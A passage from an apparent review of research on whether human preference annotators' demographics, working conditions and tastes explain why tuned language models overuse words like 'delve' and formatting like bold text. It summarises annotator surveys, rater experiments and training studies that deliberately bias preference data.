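Here $a$ is group A's share, and $p$ is how often people choose the answer with the feature. In the "delve" example, (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.60 − 0.48) gives the 8.4-point gap between the pool's 57.6% and the target population's 49.2%. If either factor is zero, the pool's makeup creates no gap.

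Those numbers were invented. Developers publish very little about the makeup of real pools, but several surveys have measured how differently groups vote.

### What developers have disclosed

The most detailed account of a commercial annotator pool is still the 2022 one for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The survey does not support Hern's explanation of "delve", but about half of the pool did not answer it, and OpenAI has not described the people who supplied the later data for ChatGPT.

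Some annotator pools are very small. Anthropic's public preference dataset has 115 annotators, but 28 of them supplied most of the preference labels, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

Later reports on leading models disclosed less. OpenAI withheld all details of dataset construction and training method from its 2023 GPT-4 report. Meta's Llama 2 paper, also from 2023, describes the tests that annotators had to pass but gives no breakdown of their nationality, age or education. When the journalist Josh Dzieza investigated the annotation industry for *New York* magazine that year, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not comment on how many annotators they used, what they paid or where the annotators lived.

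News reports give some information about who the annotators are. *Time* reported in 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI in Kenya, paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse. *The Washington Post* reported the same year that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked for Remotasks, a Scale AI platform that also recruited in Kenya and Nigeria until it closed there in 2024. But Sama's workers were labelling toxic text for a filter, not choosing the better of two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that public sources rarely show whether the same people do both kinds of work.

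Outsiders don't know the nationality, age, schooling or pay of the annotators for today's models, or how many votes each person casts. The pools may have changed a great deal since 2022. Reuters reported in 2025 that one supplier, Surge AI, had contracted with over a million people, and such firms now also recruit specialists in fields like medicine and law.

### Differences between groups

Researchers have built several datasets that record who preferred what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people around the world talk to 21 language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed people in five countries, then collected a preference dataset, Community Alignment, in the same countries. MultiPref has four judgments of every pair of answers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present the largest dataset, HUMAINE,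 in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful sampling matters.

| Dataset | People | Countries or groups | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries; all English speakers | Rate up to four models' replies in their own conversations |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Choose among four prepared answers to each of 20 everyday prompts |
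| Community Alignment | 3,603 | The same five countries | Choose the best of four answers, for set prompts and their own |
| MultiPref | 227 | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair | Compare two answers, for 10,461 pairs |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US and UK, by age, ethnicity and politics | Talk to two models at once and pick the better one |

In the five-country survey, countries hardly differ on one feature but clearly differ on another. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. For most prompts, one answer leaned towards traditional values and another towards secular ones, or one leaned towards security and another towards self-expression. A third answer was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

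People within each country varied widely in their values, but the spread looked much the same in all five countries. The World Values Survey, which asks about matters like God and abortion, does find differences between countries on the same value dimensions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that they found little difference because their prompts were everyday requests, such as travel tips or a wedding toast. On such prompts, using annotators from only one of these countries would introduce little error about values, provided they were representative of that country.

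The default answer, by contrast, was much more popular in some countries than in others. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If the other three answers were equally popular with each other, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the American votes would place the default about 1.5 above each of them, and one fitted to the Indian votes would place it about 0.5 above. It's unclear what people liked about the default. Professional translators worked from English originals, so translation may explain some of the gap.

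*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found agreement between groups. For each scenario, ten people judged which of two actions was preferable, for a total of about 23,000 judgments. All the recorded demographic groups chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Most of the annotators lived in the US or the UK, so the result provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

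Age mattered most in HUMAINE. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Still, the age differences are relevant because the InstructGPT respondents were plainly unrepresentative in age. HUMAINE's votes are available for reanalysis, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a release of 174,000 votes on 33 models.

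PRISM shows larger shifts by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is probably chance, since random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Kirk and colleagues also steered participants towards values and controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement, so everyday requests may produce smaller differences.

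They then tested the effect of an unrepresentative pool by drawing 100 people from one group, choosing the model those people rated highest on average, and measuring how well it suited everyone else. In the US, models chosen by men suited the population less well than models chosen by a representative pool. Models chosen by white participants had a higher average rating across the population than a representative pool's choices, but suited non-white participants less well. An average over all users can therefore hide harm to a minority. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, so even a representative pool would have left most people with a model they didn't like best.

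### Differences within groups and within one person

Annotators who follow the same instructions for the same task often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that annotators favoured different answers in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, excluding those where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with three to five annotators per pair.

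They also examined a sample of these disagreements by hand. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Formatting and aesthetic taste were also common causes. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how an answer should be written, which includes preferences for particular words. These figures do not measure whether such preferences differ between groups of annotators.

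In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a person's demographic group predicts their judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, and trained a language model to predict each rating. Giving the model the rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it the rater's ID number improved them far more. Demographic details barely helped for people absent from the training data. The earlier gain had come mainly from people whose combination of details was unique and so identified them as an ID number would. The result suggests that much of the variation in taste is individual, although rating a text for politeness is a different task from choosing an answer.

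A small pool of annotators can match the population on every demographic measure and still differ from it in average preference, because individuals vary. Suppose people choose the answer with "delve" half the time on average, but individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average for a pool of 28 people who vote equally often then has a standard error of 2.8 points. About one such pool in six would choose the word at least 52.8% of the time, giving a reward gap of 0.11 or more. At β = 10, that gap is enough to triple the use of a word that started in 1% of answers.

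People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone had a fixed preference and made mistakes at random, this rate would mean that one vote in five went to the answer the person liked less. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons concerned how a chatbot should use its memory of the user. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the researchers kept only the strong ones for their tests. Most people presumably have only a slight preference between "delve into" and "explore", so their choices between such words may also be unstable.

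### When the makeup of the pool matters

A group's share of the pool matters only if membership, or a trait correlated with it, predicts how annotators vote on the feature in question. Nationality is often a stand-in for such a trait. If a liking for "delve" comes from schooling in formal English, a pool of American law graduates might reward the word as much as a Nigerian pool would. If it comes from age, a pool balanced by country but made up of people in their twenties would still be skewed. Dialect and pay could matter in the same way. A developer who knows only where the annotators live cannot tell which trait is responsible.

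The answers must also differ in the feature, or the votes cannot reveal a preference about it. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over the models, contained an answer with a traditional leaning, so annotators with strong views on tradition would have had few chances to express them. Similarly, if a word appears in 1% of answers and the developer draws two independently, only about 2% of pairs have it in exactly one answer. The reward model can still learn from those pairs if the dataset is large, but it will have far fewer of them than the total number of comparisons.

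### Who annotators are and the conditions they work in

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate an annotator's lasting traits from what they call rater state, which covers mood, attention and self-control while working. The same person might vote differently after six hours of reading about violence than when rested. They hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

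Strain on annotators shifts a pool's preferences in much the same way as an unrepresentative group does. If a fraction $f$ of the votes comes from people under strain, and strain raises their preference for a feature by $\delta$, the pool's preference moves by $f\delta$. If strain affects 20% of votes and raises the preference by 15 percentage points, the pool shifts by 3 points, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap if the pool was evenly split before. Colleagues who share shifts and material may also make similar errors. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between colleagues' votes is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

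All these numbers are illustrative. The paper reports no data and only proposes an audit and a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3, an open language model. The pilot would measure whether the model's answers are especially comforting on subjects like grief and loneliness. It could not show that strained annotators were the cause. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training, so a positive result might reflect how GPT-4o rates answers.

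Researchers could test directly whether working conditions affect votes by following the same annotators through a shift and checking whether they vote for a feature more often in the sixth hour than in the first, on comparable prompts. If two groups still differ when they have the same pay, hours and instructions, the difference more likely comes from the people themselves. MultiPref records how long each judgment took, so researchers could at least test for haste.

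Some evidence suggests that the wording of instructions affects annotators' votes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. The paper's own study of ten people found a similar drop of 0.07. However, lower agreement could simply mean that the votes became noisier. The new wording would bias the reward only if it pushed votes in one direction.

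Differences in working conditions also make it harder to apply the surveys' findings to commercial annotation. PRISM and HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid $28 to $90. Group differences measured at those rates might be larger or smaller among people who earn $2 an hour and have to work quickly.

None of these surveys shows that a trained model inherits a group's preferences. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' sampling experiment chose among finished models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tuned models, but used GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers. The surveys also compare whole answers or whole models, so separate experiments are needed to find out whether annotators like particular words.

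## Rater experiments: do annotators prefer the words that models overuse?

Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, a philosopher of science, have run two such experiments at Florida State University. In both, people chose between two versions of a scientific abstract, one of which had more of the words that chatbots overuse. People showed no overall preference in the first experiment. In the second, they chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

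### An inconclusive first attempt

Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* started with 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". ChatGPT-3.5 used these words more than scientists did, and their use in published abstracts had jumped since 2020. The researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite short medical abstracts using two prompts. One suggested four words from the list, and a script made the model revise its text until at least three listed words appeared. The other prompt forbade all 21 words and 21 similar ones.

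Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific. Each person judged five of 30 test pairs, mixed in with ten distractor pairs in which neither abstract contained any of the overused words. After removing people who failed attention checks and votes cast too fast, Juzek and Ward had 607 votes on the test pairs.

These votes slightly favored the abstracts without the listed words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). "Delve" seemed to affect the raters' choices. ChatGPT had put it in the first sentence of more than half of the word-rich abstracts, so the researchers included such abstracts in half of the 30 pairs. In those pairs, raters chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time, significantly more often than chance (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, they chose it about 48% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even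 split.

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing or grew wary of it during the task. If so, their dislike of the word is poor evidence of what the people who voted on ChatGPT's original training data thought, because those people voted before the word became notorious and had no reason to distrust it.

The researchers also blame their own materials. Forcing "surpasses" into an abstract that has nothing to do with exceeding or outperforming makes the abstract worse, and raters may have been reacting to that. The researchers also split the pairs by "delve" only after noticing how often ChatGPT had used it, and they collected fewer votes than planned. With 607 votes, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a preference as small as 52.4%.

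### Finding words that appear after tuning

For the experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward made a new list of overused words by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version also went through instruction tuning (imitating example answers) and DPO. The researchers gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. They used GPT-4o to remove stray commentary from the output, then compared how often each word appeared in the roughly two million words from each version.

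| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The list contains some noise. A few of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct used that word in its continuations while Base did not. The largest increases are also imprecise, because a rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses. But the list as a whole captures the familiar overuse of certain words. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used all but one of them significantly more than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts.

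The researchers then scored texts by their use of these words. Each use of a word adds its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" rose by about 8,340%, so each use adds 8.3 points. "Revolutionize" adds 1.2, and "of" adds 0.002.

To get abstracts that used the words naturally, they had GPT-4o reduce 50 real abstracts to keywords and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded abstracts that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 words from the India experiment. Excluding those words was meant to avoid the backlash against "delve", but it also meant that the experiment did not test that word. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths. The word-rich versions scored 7.2 on average and the word-poor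 ones 1.7.

Llama wrote the two versions separately, so they also differ in sentence structure and emphasis and are not true counterfactual pairs. Juzek and Ward looked for other features that might explain a preference and found no clear pattern, but could not rule one out.

### A small preference with a wide margin of error

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, again through Prolific, from parts of the Global South where many people use English. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and five checks.

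The researchers excluded 187 participants (46.8%). Eleven had finished too few pairs, 158 had failed attention checks in which a sentence in the middle of an abstract told them to click the left button, and 18 had repeatedly voted in less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time. That left 4,039 votes, about 135 per pair.

The word-rich version got 52.4% of the votes. A chi-square test puts the probability of a result this uneven below 1% if people had no preference, but it treats every vote as independent, even though all the votes came from 213 people and 30 pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reports a very large test statistic (z = 33.2), but that statistic compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and the 95% confidence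 interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. The best guess is that people slightly prefer the words, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The preference also varied between pairs. The model's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 8 points, so raters would favor the version with fewer of the overused words in more than a third of similar pairs.

When the version rich in overused words contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. The researchers noticed this after the experiment, and the averages imply that only about eight pairs contained the word. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had.

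This result counts against the idea that annotators' tastes explain the list, because "nuanced" is the word whose use rose most. Llama's annotators may have liked the word before people learned to distrust it. But if votes against a listed word can be explained by raters' awareness that it is associated with AI, no vote can count against the hypothesis. Researchers would need to measure that awareness separately, for instance by asking raters afterwards which words they associate with AI.

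### What a preference of 52.4% could do

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 52.4% is a reward gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} = 0.096.$$

Tuning to the optimum multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{0.096\beta}$. If 1% of the base policy's answers have the feature, the share rises to about 6.5% at β = 20 and 55% at β = 50. A preference that raters would hardly notice could therefore make the feature conspicuous in the tuned model's answers.

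However, these pressures are very high. At β = 4, which is roughly equivalent to the strongest selection that Aouad and colleagues tested, the share rises only to 1.5%.

The gap of 0.096 is also for several words combined, since Juzek and Ward chose pairs that differed in as many listed words as possible. If six words contributed equally, each would have a gap of 0.016, equivalent to winning 50.4% of comparisons, and even at β = 50 a word's share would rise only from 1% to 2.2%. Raters may like one of the six much more than the others, but the experiment cannot show which.

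They bundled the words because testing random pairs of abstracts would have required too many ratings. Distinguishing 50.4% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 62,500 comparisons. Reward models have the same problem. Few randomly drawn pairs differ in a word that appears in 1% of answers, so 62,500 useful comparisons would require a dataset of about 3 million. A reward model could more easily learn to score polished, formal wording higher in general, which would make many such words more common at once.

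### Whose preference is it?

Even if the participants really do like these words, that is evidence of an unrepresentative pool only if the target population doesn't share the preference. The larger experiment had no participants from the Global North, so it can't test this. If Americans and Britons would also choose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time, the pool is representative for these words, and the overuse people complain about must have another cause, such as overshoot. A comparison with the India experiment doesn't help, because it used different texts and words.

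In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human prose with AI prose. When the AI worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. The groups differed in expertise rather than region, but a study of either group alone would have given a misleading picture of readers in general.

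Juzek and Ward discuss several explanations for annotators' preference for the overused words, including age. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all these words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so the preference may reflect young adults' taste for newer vocabulary.

Dialect and region, which are easy to confuse, might also affect which words raters prefer. If "delve" is more common in Nigerian English, Nigerians might prefer it because it sounds normal to them. But people in Lagos could also favour elaborate formal prose because local schools and employers reward it, even if "delve" is no more common there. A preliminary check of corpora from different varieties of English found none in which the overused words were especially frequent.

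*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of those languages. Annotators' preference for one dialect's vocabulary would not by itself predict this, but it could still contribute, because a preference learned from English feedback could carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

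The remaining explanation is that annotators skim. When they have to judge unfamiliar text quickly, they may treat certain words as a sign of quality because spotting them is faster than assessing the content. Annotators in real preference data favor jargon by about the right amount. In a sample examined in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, but some of those answers may have been better in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, notes that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

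If skimming is the cause, the larger experiment probably understated the effect, because its participants earned about $15 an hour and the researchers removed many who weren't reading. The discarded votes could provide an easy first test. The skimming explanation would gain support if the excluded participants chose the version with more of the overused words more often than the careful participants did. If they split evenly, they may just have been clicking at random.

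Knowing that AI was involved in a text doesn't always make people more critical of it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose among research abstracts that were written by a person, written by an AI, or edited by an AI. When they were told which was which, 55% chose the AI-edited abstract, but they showed no significant preference when they had to guess. Being told that an AI edited a text may affect readers differently from noticing a word that suggests it.

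People's complaints about AI writing are also an unreliable guide to which texts they prefer, so someone who mocks "delve" online might still choose a paragraph that contains it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer AI-improved versions of scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement, but the five interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing.

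### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would have raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a few overused words. Researchers could make these pairs by taking chatbot answers and replacing the overused words with plain equivalents, such as "delve into" with "examine". Researchers could also include pairs that differ in equally rare and formal words that models do not overuse, to check whether raters simply like formal vocabulary.

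They would then show the same pairs to younger and older adults in, say, Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States, at the same hourly pay. To separate the effects of region and dialect, they would include people who grew up with one variety of English and now live among speakers of another, such as Nigerians who moved to Britain as adults. They would give a random half of the raters a tight time limit. At the end, they would ask everyone which words they associate with AI.

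| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Age | Younger raters like the words more than older raters do in every country |
| Region | Liking depends on where raters live, whichever English they grew up with |
| Dialect | Liking depends on the English raters grew up with, wherever they live |
| Skimming | Raters with a time limit like the words more in every group |
| Awareness | Raters who associate a word with AI vote against it more often |

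More than one of these explanations could be true. The skimming test would be the most conclusive, because researchers can assign time limits at random but cannot assign ages or countries. Groups from different countries would probably also differ in education and their reasons for doing online surveys, so researchers would have to record those too.

The experiment would need about 6,800 usable votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group at 52.4% and another at 50%. Juzek and Ward got about ten usable votes per recruit, so each group would need roughly 670 recruits, or more if people's tastes vary widely. Testing single words this way would be impractical, so the pairs would still have to differ in several words.

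### Did human feedback put the words there?

Nobody seems to have published a replication with new raters. Later work has examined models' outputs instead. For example, Chooi's *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* tests the regional explanation by comparing Llama's writing with Nigerian and American English. Some of this work calls into question the assumption in both rater experiments that human preferences made these words common.

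The list of words from Llama reflects everything Meta did between Base and Instruct, including instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward considered human feedback the most plausible cause of overuse because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning leads to it. Parikh has since found a case in which it does, reported in *The One-Word Census* (2026). Asked to "pick a word", 105 language models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then asked the version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from each training stage the same question about 200 times. The base version never answered "serendipity". The rate rose to 14% after fine-tuning on example answers, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

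The preference stage made the word rarer, even though its rate rose from 0% at the first stage to 2% at the last. Comparing only those two stages would naturally suggest that human preferences caused the rise. One-word answers are very different from abstracts, so "underscore" may have a different history, but a gap between Base and Instruct still cannot show which stage produced it.

Broader comparisons have the same ambiguity. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their tuned counterparts continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. Tuning as a whole creates a recognisable style, but this comparison doesn't show how much of that style comes from preference data.

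Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the word comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. Their measure compares the Instruct model's use of a word with Base use and with human use, takes the smaller increase, and subtracts any overuse already present in Base. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of Base passages and 20% of Instruct passages, the smaller increase is 8 points and Base overuse is 2, so the word scores 6. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all score highly. They call the measure a "preference shift", but their Instruct models had also gone through instruction tuning, so it cannot fully separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

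Rater experiments can't separate the effect of preference votes from that of example answers either. People might like "underscore" for the same reason that the writers of example answers use it, in which case the votes would match the model's habit without one causing the other. Juzek and colleagues propose searching OLMo's public training data for the patterns their measure detects, and training models on controlled doses of a bias to see whether it appears in their behaviour.

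## Training experiments: what happens when the preference data are changed on purpose

Researchers have run several experiments close to what Juzek and colleagues propose, though none used real annotators' word preferences. They change the preference data, keep the rest of the training the same and compare the resulting models. Any difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the data.

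### Feedback from different groups of people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tuned models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 participants through Prolific, about half living in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filters and varied a great deal, because the researchers had told it to write some as an empathetic person and others as a believer in patriarchy.

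The groups rated this material differently. With age, country, politics and ethnicity held constant, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'.

Ali and colleagues then made a training set from each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

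| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference, pooled over seven models | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

The differences in emotional awareness amount to about five answers in a hundred. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and the difference in toxicity is about a seventh of that. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. When they trained on the majority rating for each answer instead of every individual rating, the reduction shrank to 0.158, though some of that loss may be due to the smaller number of training examples.

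The group comparison used DPO, without a reward model, and treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. The study also applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to ratings from all the groups together, but the reward came from a fixed table. An answer earned 1 if a participant strongly disagreed that it was toxic, 0.5 for a neutral rating and 0 for strong agreement. The study therefore connects annotators to the tuned policy but does not show what a reward model would have learned from them.

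### Did the models inherit the groups' tastes?

DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair. If men rated every answer less toxic than women did, always by the same amount, the order and the training pairs would stay the same. So a uniform difference in ratings would not make a model tuned on women's feedback less toxic than one tuned on men's.

Something else about the ratings must therefore differ. Men may rank some answers differently from women, or they may rate more answers at the mild end of the scale, producing ties that DPO can't learn from. In the second case, men and women have the same preference, but the women's ratings provide more evidence of it. Men's ratings were probably not just noisier, since agreement about toxicity was equally low within each gender (0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

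The p-values also don't account for variation between participants. All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so the pooled result suggests that the difference would recur with other models, but not with other people. Individuals vary so much that models tuned on two random halves of the women might also differ by a few hundredths, but Ali and colleagues did not test this. The problem is greatest for the ethnic comparison, because only 138 participants were Black.

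Another difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini judged the tuned models. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberals did, yet models tuned on conservatives' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness than those tuned on liberals' ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores may simply reflect a standard closer to the liberals'. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but researchers would need conservatives' own ratings of a model's answers to find out whether it serves them.

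Ali and colleagues found group differences only in the quality whose ratings were used for tuning. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models tuned on men's (p = 0.86). Models tuned on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50 for politics and 0.88 for ethnicity).

This is odd, because the overall effect of tuning did spread from one trait to the other. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from tuning on emotional-awareness ratings. If the gender difference had spread in proportion, it would have changed emotional awareness by only about 0.01, too little for this experiment to detect. The political comparison is more informative. Tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings cut toxicity by about 0.15,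 so a proportional spread would have made the models tuned on liberals' ratings about 0.09 less toxic than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, which the experiment should have detected.

If this holds more widely, annotators' votes on a particular feature matter more than their general outlook. A politically unbalanced pool of annotators would change a model's vocabulary only if its members also voted differently on the words, or on something that tends to occur with them. But all seven models were "uncensored" versions, which had more room to become less toxic than a commercial chatbot has, so the effects may not be the same size in commercial chatbots.

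### Adding a taste for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to study formatting, which is much closer to word choice than toxicity is. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers judged by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the formatting under study. To add a bias, they took answers with bold text or lists, paired each with a copy stripped of that formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred.

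They mixed small numbers of these pairs into the data and trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tested each reward model on 200 counterfactual pairs for each kind of formatting and counted how often the formatted version scored higher. In every row of the table except the last, the added pairs favour only the formatting named in the column heading.

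| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list | 83.0% | 80.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The few added pairs had such a large effect partly because they were unanimous and the researchers had removed all other evidence about the formatting. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a finite reward gap when annotators are divided, but when they choose the feature every time, a larger gap always lowers the loss a little further, so the gap keeps growing until training stops. Real annotators disagree about bold text. A pool with a mild preference for it would have to label many more pairs to have a clear effect, and the gap would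 settle at a modest size.

### From the biased reward to the model's answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next tuned policies with the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had been fine-tuned only on example answers and rarely used bold text. For DPO, they used the reward model instead of annotators to create training pairs, taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to each prompt. They ran DPO once on all the prompts and, separately, in three rounds that each used a third of the prompts and new answers from the current policy. They also used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

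| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Three rounds had a larger effect than one because the penalty for drifting in each new round applied to the distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, so the policy could drift a little further every time. The amount of data does not explain the difference. After the first of the three rounds, on 20,000 prompts, the policy already used about as much formatting as the policy tuned once on all 60,000.

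Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of a list by only about 3.4, although the reward model scored the formatted version higher about equally often (83% of the time for bold and 80% for lists). These percentages don't include the size of the score difference, and the effect of tuning depends on that size. An auditor who reports only the percentages could therefore miss that tuning will increase one kind of formatting much more than another.

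The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares answers, rose from 10.2% before tuning to 33.1% after three rounds of DPO. A developer could easily have taken this for a success, but some of the gain may have come from the formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text when Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested it.

It is hard to tell how much of the rise in formatting came from the biased pairs, because ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much. For comparison, the researchers list two earlier models tuned from the same starting point, with reward models trained on larger datasets without the added pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, and the other used lists in 57.4%.

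### Why the unaltered reward model amplified formatting too

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already formatted heavily, with four reward models. Bold text and lists became more common even with the one trained on no biased pairs. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model trained on both biases raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model trained on no biased pairs also raised both shares, though the biased ones usually raised them more.

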